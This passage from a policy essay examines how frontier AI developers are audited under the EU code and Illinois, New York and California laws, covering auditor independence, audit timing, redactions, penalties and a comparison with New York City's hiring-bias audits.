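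The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is the code's weak point. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a sufficient search. Few people are qualified to test for biological weapons risks, and some of them may be busy or dislike the developer's terms. If the search fails, the developer still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, though it must take the extra uncertainty into account. The EU could fix most of this problem by keeping its own list of evaluators and assigning one whenever a search fails.

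### Who audits the developers?

Brundage and colleagues want audits to examine the whole company as well as its models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. A good test of a public model says little about whether thieves could steal it, or about a more powerful model that only the company's staff can use. The researchers propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

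- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. This matches the best practice of late 2025.
- Level 2 involves more private information, less trust in the company's statements and a review of risks across the company. The researchers recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to take progressively less on trust. At level 4 they could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level is yet feasible.

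This kind of label would have helped in New York City, where a calculation on real applicants and one on random scores could both be called bias audits. But the label doesn't measure how safe a model is, because a company could pass a level 1 audit with an excellent safety record or with weaknesses that only a deeper audit would find.

The proposal's supporters also have interests in it. Several of the researchers work for evaluators that could gain business from mandatory audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, and insurers would benefit from better information about the risks they cover. AVERI has also accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and much of the proposal would make the auditors' own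 work harder.

Auditors in Illinois, unlike those in New York City, will have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions can protect secrets, but if the developer applies them too widely, auditors will find it hard to check one document against another or to defend their conclusions later.

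In Illinois, the developer still hires and pays the auditor. The law forbids either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the auditor may hope to be hired again. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment, central payment and rechecks together greatly reduced false reports. These measures would be easier to introduce for a handful of frontier developers than for an unknown number of employers. Illinois will collect fees from the developers to administer its law, so it could collect the auditors' pay in the same way.

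Brundage and colleagues recommend less drastic measures: disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They say researchers should urgently explore other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 partly address the need for such a body.

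A shortage of qualified people may limit all of these reforms. Suppose only three firms can audit a frontier developer. If one advises the developer and another has just hired its former staff, only one firm without these conflicts is left, and the state can't assign auditors at random. The state could start by assigning someone to recheck part of each audit, which takes less time than a full audit.

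### Is a yearly audit enough?

Leading developers release new models every few months, so a yearly report can be out of date by the time it is published. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, starting in January 2029, and its audit covers that calendar year. If the auditor takes three months and the developer uses the 30 days that Illinois allows for publication, the report will appear around the end of April 2030. By then the first model will have been in use for over 15 months, and the developer will have released three more.

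This matters less for the parts of a company that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and how well it protects its models from theft. Brundage and colleagues would examine these parts periodically, review a company after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor its software automatically in between. They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change. The EU code already links tests to events by requiring a full assessment before release and after certain changes. It also calls for lighter tests at set points during development.

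Testing only before public release would miss risks from a developer's internal use of a model. A developer may use a new model for months to write code or do research before customers can buy it. The US state laws address this by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are more frequent than the audits, but the developers write them themselves.

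### Who checks the reports?

An authority that checks frontier developers has fewer companies to watch than New York City's consumer agency, but each case is far more technical. The city's officials missed faults that a short checklist would have caught. An authority would need more than a checklist to tell whether a developer has underestimated a model's ability to design a virus.

Money should be less of a problem than it was for the city, because New York State and Illinois will both charge large developers for the cost of running their acts. Finding staff may be harder. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter said the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people and needed better pay and faster recruitment to compete for them.

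Illinois also limits what its officials can see. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the audit report before publishing it, and may make the same redactions in the copy it sends to the state. It must describe and justify these redactions as far as secrecy permits. But officials can't check an audit well if the company has removed the most important findings. The state could let them read the full report at the developer's office, where auditors may have to read the evidence behind it.

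Complaints may work better for frontier models than they do in hiring, because an engineer may see a developer skip a test, while a rejected applicant rarely knows what the software did. California and Illinois protect employees who work on serious safety risks if they report either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. New York's amended act contains no such protection. Employees may still keep quiet out of loyalty or fear for their careers, so their reports can supplement inspections but can't replace them.

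### What follows from a bad result?

The state laws set clearer consequences for a bad result than New York City's hiring law, which has no pass mark. A frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. In Illinois, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

These fines are small for the companies they apply to. A developer just above the revenue limit would pay at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue for a first violation, and one with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.01%. Delaying an important model by a month could cost either far more. Bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent, so it is important that the public can understand the audit.

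Penalising developers for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer takes a legal risk if it commits to stop a release when a model passes a certain test, but it is almost impossible to prove that a developer broke a commitment to "consider appropriate measures". Auditors of the EU's online platforms had to assess similarly vague duties and mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring each framework to state which result would trigger which safeguard, while letting developers choose the numbers.

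The auditor's recommendations in Illinois are not binding. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but lawyers may also have told the New York employers not to publish. A frontier developer can't legally keep quiet in the same way, but it can keep its most candid assessments with its lawyers or pressure the auditor to write a vague report.

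The EU has more power to demand a correction, because the Commission can request access to a model and order a recall. But a recall can't retrieve a model that anyone could download, or undo misuse that has already happened. Correcting a frontier model before release therefore matters more than it does for a hiring tool, which an employer can still change after the first audit. A known fault can also last a long time even when the law requires the tool's owner to act on it, as happened with the US prison risk tool PATTERN.

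### How good is the comparison?

A biased hiring tool affects people in thousands of routine decisions, so an auditor can count the results. Evaluators of frontier models can't count past catastrophes, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of testing, so they have to predict harm from what a model can do in artificial conditions. This makes the statistical lessons from hiring much less useful, and is a good reason not to look for a frontier version of the impact ratio. The lessons about incentives apply better. A company has just as much reason to choose a favourable test when the harm is rare, and events are less likely to expose that choice soon.

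Frontier developers also know far more about their products than most employers know about their hiring software. They employ many of the best researchers in the field, and the largest had published safety frameworks before any law required it. An outside auditor with a checklist might add little, and staff preparing documents for the audit will have less time for real tests. Regulators should take this lost testing time seriously, particularly while good evaluators are scarce.

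But the people who know a system best can make mistakes or face pressure to approve it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose regulators relied too much on a manufacturer with deep expertise. The US Justice Department designed its own prison tool, but outside reviewers with access to the code found errors its developers had missed. Developers' knowledge of their own systems is a strong reason to let them run most of the tests, but it hardly justifies preventing others from repeating them.

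The hardest objection to answer is that frontier audits need more secrecy than New York City's, so they can't rely on public scrutiny to the same extent. Outsiders found many of the faults in the city's audits only because the reports were public, and those reports contain little that would be dangerous to publish. A detailed report on how a frontier model helped with a biological weapon could help someone make one. Giving more people access to a model's internal workings also increases the risk of theft.

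A developer can safely publish who carried out a test, when, for how long, with what access and on which version of the model. It could also say whether the result crossed a threshold without revealing the dangerous task. Officials with security clearance could read the rest, and a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests in a secure room. Financial auditors and security testers already examine confidential material under strict contracts. Letting someone the developer didn't choose see the full results becomes more important when the developer has to withhold more from the public.
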